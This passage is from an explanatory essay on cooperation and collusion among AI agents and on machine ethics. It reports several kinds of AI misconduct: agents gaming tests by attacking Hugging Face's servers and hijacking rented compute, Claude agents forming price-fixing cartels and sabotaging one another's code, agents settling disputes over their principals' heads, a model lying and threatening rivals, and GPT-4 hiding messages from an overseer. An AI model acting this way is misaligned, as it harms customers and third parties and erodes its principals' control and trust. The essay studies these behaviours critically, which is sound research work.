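Newer models were better at discounting the liar, and the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as the lies became more frequent. When the facts were scattered among the agents, the groups must have failed to exchange them or to give them enough weight, because a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, agents voting by coin toss would have given the better option a majority 31 percent of the time. Some models did worse than that, presumably because the shared facts misled them.

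The failures in the second experiment were failures of skill. They are not evidence about the agents' willingness to cooperate, because all the agents shared the goal of finding the right answer and none could gain by withholding a fact. Anthropic notes that groups of people make the same mistake, since they tend to discuss what everyone already knows and to drop a lone objection once they seem to agree.

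Making agents more skeptical in general would help them against a lying scout but make them even less likely to listen to the one colleague with a decisive fact. People handle this partly through institutions. Courts discount testimony from a witness who stands to gain but also protect a lone witness, and a reputation for honesty gives a speaker something to lose. Anthropic concludes that the models understand in the abstract that sources have motives and that agreement is not proof, but are not disposed to act on this without a prompt. Similarly, three models in the risk game could compare the payoffs correctly but still gave the same amount.

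### What funders are asking for

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's page about the paper. The foundation has since joined larger funders in a call for proposals worth up to $10 million, announced in June 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*. Its partners are Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Google's charitable arm, Google.org.

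The call asks for work in four areas:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces and simulated work between organizations
- the science of agent networks, including how new abilities emerge in groups and how networks fail
- tests of the systems that agents will use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments
- ways to monitor and control large populations of agents after their release

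In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues mostly wanted to build agents and institutions that cooperate well. The new call still covers commitment and reputation, but it is mainly about what could go wrong when many agents interact, and it draws on Hammond and colleagues' classification of multiagent risks. It focuses on agents with different principals, the case with the least evidence. Most of the experiments described here used copies of one model, and even the mixed groups in the risk game had only two models at a time.

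According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's text of the call, exploratory projects can receive up to $300,000 and more ambitious ones between $300,000 and $1 million, with each project lasting one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at the maximum grant. Companies can take part but cannot lead a project, and applicants must show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem they want to study. Applications closed on August 8, and the funders planned to announce their decisions in autumn 2026.

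## Collusion and conflict, and who is hurt by them

A simple argument for building cooperative agents has three premises:

1. Agents that cooperate make their group better off.
2. Whatever makes the group better off makes things better overall.
3. More cooperative agents cooperate more often and more successfully.

If all three premises are true, more cooperative agents make things better overall. The first is close to true by definition and the third is hard to dispute, but the second is false when the group's gains come from other people's losses.

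Suppose two agents are the only bidders for a painting with a reserve price of 100. The first agent's principal would pay up to 500 and the second's up to 450. If the agents compete, the price rises to about 450. If the second agent stays out in return for a share of the savings, the first gets the painting for 100. The same person gets the painting either way, so the agents' cooperation creates no value and only transfers about 350 from the seller to the pair.

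The second premise could instead say that things get better overall when the group gains more than outsiders lose. Whether more cooperative agents are beneficial would then depend on the opportunities they meet. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to help people overall, which in effect assumes that chances to create value will outweigh chances to take it from others.

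### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multiagent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal take incompatible actions. In one experiment, a model trained on American driving rules moved right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and a model trained on Indian rules moved left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

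Conflict occurs when agents with partly opposed goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing are examples. Hammond and colleagues also imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If many assistants did this, all their users would find it harder to get a table.

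Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. It usually hurts outsiders, such as customers, but it can also hurt the people in charge of the agents. Some proposals for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system to check another, and these fail if the two work together to deceive their overseers.

More cooperation would solve miscoordination and conflict, but collusion is itself a form of cooperation, so the argument for cooperative agents is less persuasive once collusion is considered. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but they warn that greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse.

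### What buyers lose when sellers cooperate

Suppose three agents sell the same phone case, which costs each of their firms 10. Every day, 90 buyers will pay up to 16 and another 30 will pay up to 12. Buyers choose the cheapest seller, and sellers with equal prices share the customers equally.

If all three charge 16, each sells 30 cases and earns 180. An agent that cuts its price to 15.99 sells to all 90 buyers and earns about 539. The others then have a reason to go lower, and the undercutting stops only at about 10, below which they would sell at a loss.

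| Price | Cases sold | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' total gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10, after competition** | 120 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| **16, by agreement** | 90 | 540 | 0 | 540 |

A buyer gains the difference between what a case is worth to them and its price. When the price rises from 10 to 16, buyers lose 600. Sellers receive 540 of this, and the other 60 goes to no one, because the 30 buyers who would have paid only 12 go without a case.

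From the sellers' side, this is a social dilemma, and repetition can solve it in the same way as it does for two routing agents. Suppose the sellers charge 16 until one of them undercuts, after which they all charge 10 forever. If trade continues for another day with probability δ, a loyal seller expects 180/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts gets almost 540 once and nothing afterward. Staying loyal pays if

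180/(1 − δ) ≥ 540

so δ must be at least 2/3. With n sellers, each gets 1/n of the profit and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Eight sellers would need a δ of at least 7/8, since each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting.

### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Economists found such behavior in programs much simpler than language models. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of programs set prices for similar but not identical products. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. It kept a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. After each period, it updated one entry:

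new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs started by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest estimates. Nobody had programmed them to collude, and they could not exchange messages.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0, the profit under competition, to 100 percent, the profit if one monopolist set both prices. The programs reached 70 to 90 percent. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with lower prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. When the researchers set δ to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the figure fell to 16 percent, and much of that could come from the limited choice of prices. This is good evidence that the expected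 retaliation kept prices high.

However, with typical settings the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is too long for a real firm to experiment.

Language models do not have this limitation, because they have learned a great deal about pricing before they set their first price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in nearly the same market for 300 periods and told each agent to maximize long-term profit, but not how to do so or that its competitor was a computer. Pairs of agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. In a later version of the paper, the finding also holds for GPT-5.2, a newer model.

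Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Agents told repeatedly to focus on long-term profit earned close to what a monopolist would. Those told that a lower price could increase sales set lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

Agents given the first version of the instructions also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with notes from another run that advised against a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A regulator who read either version of the instructions would have found no mention of price wars or collusion.

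Some evidence also comes from real markets. Many German gas stations adopted pricing software from 2017 onward. According to research that Hammond and colleagues describe, margins rose by 28 percent in places with two competing stations and by 9 percent across all places with competition.

### Anthropic's sellers

In the pricing experiment from its August 2026 work on multiagent systems, Anthropic had three to eight Claude agents sell goods that cost each of them 10. Each agent aimed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

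Anthropic then removed every means of direct communication. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the matching alone does not prove it, because agents competing as hard as possible would also end up with identical prices, at about 10. Telling collusion from competition requires knowing how far above 10 the prices settled, which Anthropic does not report.

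Models other than Claude also collude readily. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel in a simulated market to form cartels. Their instructions told them to maximize profit, did not mention collusion, and described them purely as programs for carrying out trades. Such wording may discourage a model from considering anything else, including the law.

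All these markets are much simpler than real ones, and the sellers in them are often nearly identical. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. In the phone-case market, for example, if one of the three sellers has a δ of 0.5, below the required 2/3, it gains by undercutting even though the other two would prefer to keep the price at 16. But Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the firms used different kinds of pricing agent or faced different demand.

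### Whether matching prices is collusion

If sellers never communicate and simply watch each other's prices, it is unclear whether they are colluding.

On one view, pricing algorithms that never agree on prices are not colluding, because collusion requires an agreement. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements. A practical reason is that competition also requires shops to look at their rivals' prices and match them, so a rule against matching would ban many price cuts.

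High prices can also be mistakes. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both offered a biology textbook for $24 million. Nobody was likely to pay that, so the programs were not exploiting anyone. Calvano and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an earlier experiment, in which programs with no memory held back even more output than programs that could remember and punish. A program without memory can't retaliate, so its high prices probably came from poor learning.

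The other answer is that matching can be collusion, because a buyer who pays 16 loses the same amount whether or not the sellers exchanged messages. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any case in which learning programs produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to. This definition would include the programs with no memory, even if their high prices came from poor learning.

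Under Calvano and colleagues' narrower definition, collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to keep its price high, but it does not require communication. An experimenter can check for such a scheme by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching what the others do.

Collusion here means cooperation at the expense of outsiders. By this definition, sellers that hold their prices at 16 are colluding if each could win more sales today by charging less, while sellers that match each other at 10 are not. The definition identifies who loses, but not whether the sellers' owners have broken the law or should pay for the damage.

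Copies of the same model are a harder case. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents' choices can match because of a common cause, without communication. Two copies might both choose 16 because their training makes 16 look sensible, and an investigator would find neither an agreement nor a punishment. Similarity doesn't always help the agents, though. When Anthropic had Claude agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them talk, they all adopted the same strategy, defected at the same moment and did badly.

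Banning private channels would therefore not be enough to keep prices competitive, and reading the agents' messages might not be either. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time. Rules about the market itself may work better. In other research they cite, sellers had more difficulty colluding when they had to choose from more widely spaced prices.

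### Agents with incompatible instructions

Sellers that collude hurt their customers by cooperating too well. Another of Anthropic's experiments produced the opposite problem, too little cooperation. Three copies of a Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same Python software in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic had seen something similar in real use. It ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

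At most one agent could fully carry out its instructions. But all the agents had an interest in avoiding a fight that could leave the software unusable for everyone. Suppose each principal gets 3 if the software ends up in the language it asked for, 1 if it works in another language, and 0 if it does not work. Any settlement is then better for all three principals than a fight that never ends.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and disguised what they were doing, and the sabotage became more aggressive over time.

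Anthropic classified a run as settled by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up and left it the software, and by truce if all three agreed on how to end the dispute. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Other runs ended by passivity.

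In many of the successful runs, the agents realized that the others were also following instructions. They apologized, removed their sabotage, explained the problem and asked for a human to step in. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

The 98 percent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because the classification records how a run ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. A user whose software stopped working for an hour during such a conflict would still have been harmed, even though the agents later made peace. Anthropic concludes that being good at carrying out a task does not make a model equally good at getting along with others, and that more capable models can use force sooner.

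### Settling the matter by contest

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which language's version of the software performed best. In the run that Anthropic describes, the agent using Rust won. The other two accepted the result, handed over the software and abandoned their users' instructions.

This can reasonably be called cooperation, because the agents replaced a destructive fight with a test whose result they could all check, and the losers kept to the agreement. With the payoffs above and an equal chance of winning, each principal could expect (3 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 1.7, compared with 0 from an endless fight.

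But those payoffs are based on the assumption that the users cared about speed, which was convenient to measure. The instructions did not say that they did, and the agents never asked their principals. A user may have wanted Go because everyone on the team knows it. A faster Rust version could then be worth nothing to that user, or less than the original Python.

The contest was also less neutral than it appeared. The Rust agent looked for a test the others would accept but Rust would probably win, and it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing principals were therefore bound by a contest they had not agreed to, with rules that favored a competitor.

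On balance, the contest was better than sabotage, but it still failed the principals. At most one of the three instructions could be carried out, so the losing agents were not wrong to leave their tasks unfinished. The agents were wrong to decide for themselves whose instructions would give way, because that decision belonged to their principals. They could have stopped work, restored the original software and offered the contest results as advice. They came much closer to this in the runs where they asked for a human.

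Anthropic sees a wider trade-off. People want agents that can resolve problems without constant help, but an agent that settles disputes by itself may settle them in ways its principal would have rejected.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity problems and meant each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and that roughly 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into its servers and took over computing resources that a customer had rented from another company, Modal.

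This was collusion under both parts of the definition, since the agents acted at the expense of outsiders and against the instructions of OpenAI, their principal. Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway.

Most of the agents seem to have wanted information about the software that scored their tests. Many had tasks that were impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this, and they hoped to trick the software into giving them a pass. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring software and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

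### Agents that gave up their own task

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Their report, published in August 2026, also describes agents that risked failing their own tests to get information for the group. Some experiments on the scoring system could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. Some agents looked for others with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

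One agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting its chance. After others urged it to go ahead, it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A third told it that the results would help hundreds of others and asked it to keep its promise, and the second agent appears to have agreed. Wijk and colleagues could not establish how either experiment ended. In a separate case, an agent volunteered for a risky test and its run stopped right afterward.

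Not every agent was willing. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment set it up for itself, then deleted it minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its own result too high.

These cases show that agents can persuade each other to put a group's project ahead of their assigned task. They are weaker evidence of altruism, because many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own result by seeing an answer in a forbidden way. An agent that expects to fail gives up almost nothing by volunteering, and it cooperates in the strict sense only if it could have gained by refusing. The agent with the large budget is a better example, but it too decided that its own prospects were probably close to zero.

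As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the belief was also mistaken, because OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared. Some of the agents may therefore have given up a pass that they could have obtained, though only by cheating.

Another weakness in the evidence is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out. They found no case in which it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

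### Why an agent might volunteer

*Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* argues that even a selfish agent could have a reason to accept the risk of being sacrificed for the group. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10 percent chance of passing. If one of them, chosen by lot, gives up its chance, the information it obtains raises the others' chance to 50 percent. Before the draw, each agent has a 99 percent chance of being among the others, so all of them should want to join, because their overall chance of passing rises from 10 percent to 49.5 percent (0.99 × 0.5).

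The difficulty comes after the draw, when the chosen agent has a 10 percent chance if it refuses and none if it goes ahead. A selfish agent would refuse unless something held it to the plan. Critics of the argument replied that the agents could not bind themselves or expect to meet again, so they lacked the usual support of contracts and repeated dealings. Others thought the volunteers had nothing left to lose.

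The author had suggested that training would reward agents for keeping to such plans. A commenter objected that common training methods reward the action that is best for the agent at the time, so they would teach it to refuse. The author accepted much of this and ended up finding the sacrifices somewhat mysterious.

Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three other explanations in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Developers train models to be agreeable, so an agent may give in when others keep pressing it. Models also learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people making sacrifices for a group. Some training also rewards several agents for a shared result, even if one of them does badly. Rubin presents these as hypotheses, and none requires an agent to feel solidarity.

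OpenAI favors the last explanation, according to Anderson in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. The company believes its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work under the direction of other agents. An agent with this training may treat a stranger's request like an assignment from its manager. Researchers could test this by putting models with and without such training under the same pressure from other agents.

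Anderson warns that training in the opposite direction has its own dangers. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated competition between vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this behavior to the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behavior disappeared in a later model trained without either.

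An agent that defers too readily to other agents can help them attack a company, while one that follows its own instructions too rigidly may sabotage another user's agent over a choice of programming language. Making agents more or less cooperative therefore can't solve both problems. An agent has to consider what the others are asking it to do, whether its principal would approve, and who outside the group would be hurt.

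## Machine ethics, from one agent to many

Researchers who study cooperation mostly take an agent's goal as given. Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave morally, also covers whether the agent should pursue that goal at all and what it owes to people who never instructed it, such as the buyers of an overpriced phone case.

Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, sets a modest standard by counting an agent as ethical if people would call the same behavior ethical in a human being. The designer does all the moral thinking, and the agent may follow rules without understanding the reasons for them. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, hoped for machines that act from ethical principles rather than merely conform to them. The difference matters in situations the designer did not foresee. For example, a robot that always stops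 when a person steps in front of it will also stop in a doorway during a fire, where it may block people's escape.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

Moor's weakest category, the ethical impact agent, covers any agent whose actions help or hurt someone, whether or not anyone intended this. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. The robot jockeys that replaced exploited children in Qatar's camel races also qualify.

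An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount, and a cockpit alarm warns pilots when they are close to the ground. Vices can be built in too, as when a virus makes a computer send spam.

An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant facts in many kinds of situations, decide what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles in a reasonable way. A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example of full ethical agents.

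Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, since full ones may never exist. Moor also argued that explicit agents would not need consciousness, just as a chess program does not need it to play good chess. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Alan Winfield adds that the step from impact to implicit agents is fairly small, the step from implicit to explicit agents is much bigger, and the gap between explicit and full agents is huge.

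The warehouse robot that bids for jobs under the Contract Net is an ethical impact agent, because a shelf it fetches late may hold someone's medicine. It is also an implicit ethical agent if its builders made it brake for people, and its honest bids are a built-in virtue of the same sort. It is not an explicit ethical agent, because its bids contain only a number of minutes and it has no way to represent the patient. If one shelf holds insulin and a nearer one holds phone cases, it will bid for the phone cases.

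A language-model agent is harder to classify. It can read about an unfamiliar situation, work out who might get hurt, name the principles that conflict and argue for a way to resolve them. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was that computers lacked common sense, and language models have a good deal of it. He also counted an agent as explicit if it only acts as if it had general principles. By that standard, present-day language-model agents are explicit ethical agents, though unreliable ones. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Some of the good conduct of language-model agents may also be closer to that of an implicit agent, such as a cash machine, since a trained refusal can work like a reflex. Moor allowed that the distinction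 between implicit and explicit agents is sometimes a matter of degree.

Moor proposed judging a robot's competence mainly by asking it to justify its decisions. This test is weaker for language models than for the machines Moor imagined, because language models have learned from so much human argument that they can write a persuasive justification even when it had nothing to do with the decision.

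### Designs for one machine

The oldest design is a set of rules imposed from above, and the best-known rules come from fiction. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Isaac Asimov introduced the First Law in a 1941 story and stated all three laws in another in 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey humans unless this would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Moor points out that a robot that took the First Law literally might leave its owner and roam the world preventing accidents. It might also block many of its owner's plans, since most plans involve some risk.

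In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to make the law precise enough for a program to follow. In one of their examples, a software robot, or softbot, has orders to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

They replaced the vague notion of harm with a constraint called dont-disturb. Let C be a condition that the user wants preserved, W₀ the state of the world when the agent gets its order, and Wⱼ the state after its jth action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if

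whatever satisfies C in W₀ still satisfies C in Wⱼ, for every j from 1 to n

For the softbot, C could be that a file is either on the disk or backed up on tape. Suppose it considers deleting a paper that has no backup. The planning program then has four options:

- It can go ahead if the harmful effect was already there at the start, but here the paper still exists.
- If the action does damage only under certain conditions, it can make sure that those conditions do not hold. Deletion has no such conditions.
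- It can satisfy C in another way, by copying the paper to tape first.
- It can give up this action and look for another way to free space.

If no safe plan exists, the softbot refuses the order. A weaker constraint, restore, lets the softbot disturb something as long as it undoes the change by the end. For example, a softbot that unpacks compressed files to search them should compress them again afterward. Dont-disturb takes priority over orders, which take priority over restore.

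A program can make these checks quickly, which was a main aim. But "harm" now covers only what a user has thought to list, and the agent has no duty to repair damage that existed when it started.

Weld and Etzioni found the second half of the First Law, about harm through inaction, harder to handle. They considered labelling each constraint with the agents it covers, such as "self", "Sam" or "everyone". But an agent that enforced tidiness on everyone would not know what other people were trying to do, and might clear up while they were still working. An agent might also turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers. Weld and Etzioni left this problem open.

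A second design has the agent weigh consequences. The designer supplies a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, and the agent picks the action with the best expected result. This handles trade-offs that strict rules cannot. Weld and Etzioni avoided the approach because the agent may have to compare every possible plan to find the best one. The designer also has to choose the measure and decide how far into the future to count consequences.

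A third is learning from examples. Nallur and Collier, in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, describe work on an elder-care robot that starts from cases on which ethicists agree. The program extracts general principles from these cases and uses them to rank its options in new ones. Nallur and Collier doubt that the robot could do another kind of work without retraining.

Developers of language models use examples more loosely, by training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, object that this leaves the model's values implicit in the ratings, which may come from an unrepresentative group.

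Written principles avoid some of this. Developers write a document, sometimes called a constitution, and a model judges answers against it during training, replacing many of the human ratings. Anyone can read and criticize the principles. But the model still has to interpret them, and the document does not determine how it will do so in a case its writers never considered.

### The missing second agent

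Most of these designs assume one machine facing one situation. Weld and Etzioni explicitly stipulated that the agent is "the sole cause of change", and without that assumption their dont-disturb constraint can fail. Suppose a file is stored on both disk and tape, and one softbot has orders to free space on the disk while another has orders to free space on the tape. The first may delete the disk copy because the file is on tape, and the second may erase the tape because the file is on disk. Each plan satisfies the constraint, but if the softbots act at the same time, the file is lost.

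Nallur and Collier make a similar complaint about the whole field. The approaches they reviewed have one moral agent dealing with one person, but a care home might have several robots with different jobs and different built-in ethics looking after the same residents.

Bench-Capon, a partial exception, analyzes the fable of the ant and the grasshopper as a choice that two agents face. In summer, each can work or play. An agent that works produces enough food for two, and one that plays has to ask for food in winter.

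| | Other agent works | Other agent plays |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works** | Both survive, with food to spare | It survives and decides whether the other does |
| **Agent plays** | It survives only if the other shares | Both die |

An agent that looks only at its own options cannot tell how dangerous it is to play, because the danger depends on whether the other agent will work and, if so, whether it will be generous.

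In *Autonomous Agents and Ethical Multiagent Systems*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh calls ethics "an inherently multiagent concern". Singh's main argument is about accountability, which requires at least two parties, one of whom can call the other to account. Suppose a truck has to reach a building site before the work crew. If this is only a constraint on the whole system, nobody has to answer for a failure. Instead, the truck's operator could promise the site manager to be early, the crew could promise to be late, or a dispatcher could promise to coordinate the two. The truck is supposed to arrive first in all three cases, but a different party owes the manager an explanation if it doesn't.

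Singh also objects to rules that agents are unable to break, including social laws like those of Shoham and Tennenholtz, because some violations are desirable. For example, a robot that can never leave the right-hand side of an aisle cannot steer around an injured worker. Singh prefers norms that agents can break but must then justify breaking.

There is a good case for starting with the individual instead. An agent controls only its own choice. In Bench-Capon's fable, the only way for one agent to make sure that the two don't both starve is to work. Promises and norms do little good among agents that are not disposed to keep them. The softbot that deletes its user's only copy of a paper does wrong even if it is the only agent on the computer.

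Singh could reply that the softbot and its user are already two parties. That is true, but it makes the claim much less surprising, since few people have thought that ethics concerns an agent alone in the world. If the claim is that ethics needs several artificial agents, the softbot is a counterexample. The argument does succeed for a narrower set of questions that perfecting one agent's rules cannot settle, such as who must answer for a late truck or whether two robots share a burden fairly.

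### Letting agents agree on a code

Nallur and Collier propose that designers let agents bargain over their ethics instead of choosing it for them. They take the idea from David Hume, who held that people's sense of right and wrong grows out of their dealings with each other. They expect groups of machines to arrive at different standards in this way, because human societies have.

In their scheme, agents play a long tournament made up of different games. It might start with 100 rounds of the minority game, in which each agent picks one of two options and those on the less popular side win, and continue with 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Agents adjust their strategies as they play, and the more successful ones survive into later rounds. Nallur and Collier add three abilities to this standard evolutionary setup:

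- Each agent can simulate the consequences of its actions.
- Agents can recognize each other from one game to the next.
- An agent can propose a rule for a given situation, which the others accept or reject.

Rules that last through repeated games become part of a code of conduct, and the code that most agents hold at the end is that society's ethics. Nallur and Collier had no results because they were still building the system.

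The scheme assumes that agents never deviate from a code they have agreed to, but getting agents to keep agreements is the central difficulty in a social dilemma. The code also depends on each agent's negotiating strength, so a weak agent may accept bad terms.

People outside the group have no part in the bargaining, and their welfare does not affect which agents survive. Robots in a care home, for example, might agree that the first to reach the elevator may use it. That rule would be fair and efficient for the robots, but it could leave a resident in a wheelchair waiting. Nallur and Collier acknowledge that agents might settle on a stable code that people would find unacceptable. They suggest restricting the language in which agents write rules, so that some rules are impossible to express. But somebody then has to decide which rules to exclude, so the scheme still needs the designer it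 was supposed to replace.

### Commitment, apology and guilt

*Evolutionary Machine Ethics* reviews Han and Pereira's simulations of how moral habits spread. In these simulations, a population of agents follows different strategies in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Strategies with higher payoffs are copied more often, and the researchers see which habits take over.

An agent can predict what a partner intends from its past behavior and cooperate only with partners that seem likely to cooperate too. Agents that did this beat tit for tat and similar strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even when moves sometimes went wrong and predicting carried a deduction from their payoff.

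An agent can also ask its partner to commit to cooperating before they interact. The proposer gives up some of its payoff to set up the agreement, and a partner that accepts and then defects owes compensation. This worked if the proposer gave up little compared with the benefits of cooperation, much as people hire a lawyer to buy a house but not to share a cake. If setting up the agreement took too much of the payoff, free riders won. Agents did best by relying on prediction when they could predict well and arranging a commitment otherwise.

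Raising the compensation helped only up to a point, roughly the cost of setting up the agreement plus the benefit of cooperation. For the two routing agents, relief for overflow traffic is worth 2. If an agreement costs 0.5 to set up, the limit is about 2.5. A proposer whose partner cheats then gets 0 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, the same as from ordinary mutual cooperation, so harsher penalties add little.

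An agent that defects by accident can apologize by giving its partner some of its points, and they go back to cooperating. The agent has to give up more by apologizing than it would have by cooperating. Suppose a routing agent gives up 1 point when it carries the other side's traffic. If it can apologize for 0.5, it does better to defect and apologize every day, which earns it 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 instead of 2. If an apology takes 1.5, the same strategy earns only 1.5. In the simulations, agents cooperated less when apologies were small than when there were no apologies at all. Even sincere apologies worked well only among agents that had made a commitment beforehand.

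Han and Pereira model guilt as a counter of an agent's own offenses. When the count reaches a threshold, the agent penalizes itself and changes its behavior. Agents that did this unconditionally lost out to agents without guilt. Guilt spread only when agents atoned on the condition that any partner that had defected atoned too.

These results come from simulated populations of agents with simple strategies, and they do not show that a language model trained to apologize would behave better. But they identify conditions that a designer could easily get wrong, such as the minimum an agent must give up when it apologizes.

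In all these games, only the players receive payoffs, so a habit succeeds if it earns more for the agents that have it, regardless of how it affects anyone else. In games where a group contributes to a shared benefit, agents could respond to members that refused to commit either by abandoning the project or by restricting those members' access to it. Restricting access led to higher contributions, especially in large groups. Restricting access is reasonable toward a free rider, but it would also shut out a person who has no agent and so no way to commit.

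### A duty to cooperate

*Designed to Cooperate* (Loke, 2021) is about robots and self-driving cars that belong to different owners and share streets, sidewalks and parking spaces. Loke argues that designers should make such machines cooperative from the start, and that a machine that does not cooperate in a shared public space is behaving unethically.

The argument draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Loke derives two instructions from it. A machine should try cooperating before considering anything else, and it should choose the action it would want all the machines to take, instead of the one that is best for itself given what the others do.

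The two instructions often agree. If two hunters can share a stag worth 3 to each, or separately catch rabbits worth 2, both instructions lead them to hunt the stag. But if a rabbit is worth 4, machines that always try cooperation first still hunt the stag and get 3 each, while machines that consider what all of them should do will hunt rabbits separately and get 4. The second instruction is the better guide, but it is harder to apply when machines value the outcomes differently, since each may reach a different answer. A machine that follows it in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates, and so can be exploited by one that ignores it. Loke accepts this risk and does not offer a general solution.

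In practice, a delivery robot and a cleaning robot would make way for each other, machines would warn each other of hazards, and some would help others that had broken down. Loke suggests that cities could test robots before allowing them on the streets, much like a driving test, or provide rules of cooperation for robots to download.

In one of the proposal's examples, robots from different makers move in single file through a narrow stretch of sidewalk to leave room for pedestrians, even though this slows them down. But the concern for people outside the group comes from the example, not the principle. "All of us" in Loke's second instruction refers to the machines, and Loke is unsure whether the instruction would work in a group that included humans. Loke also notes that cooperating because it benefits the agent is different from cooperating because it is right, and that the right choice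 may leave the agent worse off.

### Rewarding a model for moral choices

Tennant and colleagues put moral principles directly into the training of a language-model agent. They had Gemma 2 2B, a model small enough to run on a personal device, play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 4 and the other got 0. After each batch of games, the researchers adjusted the model to make well-rewarded choices more likely.

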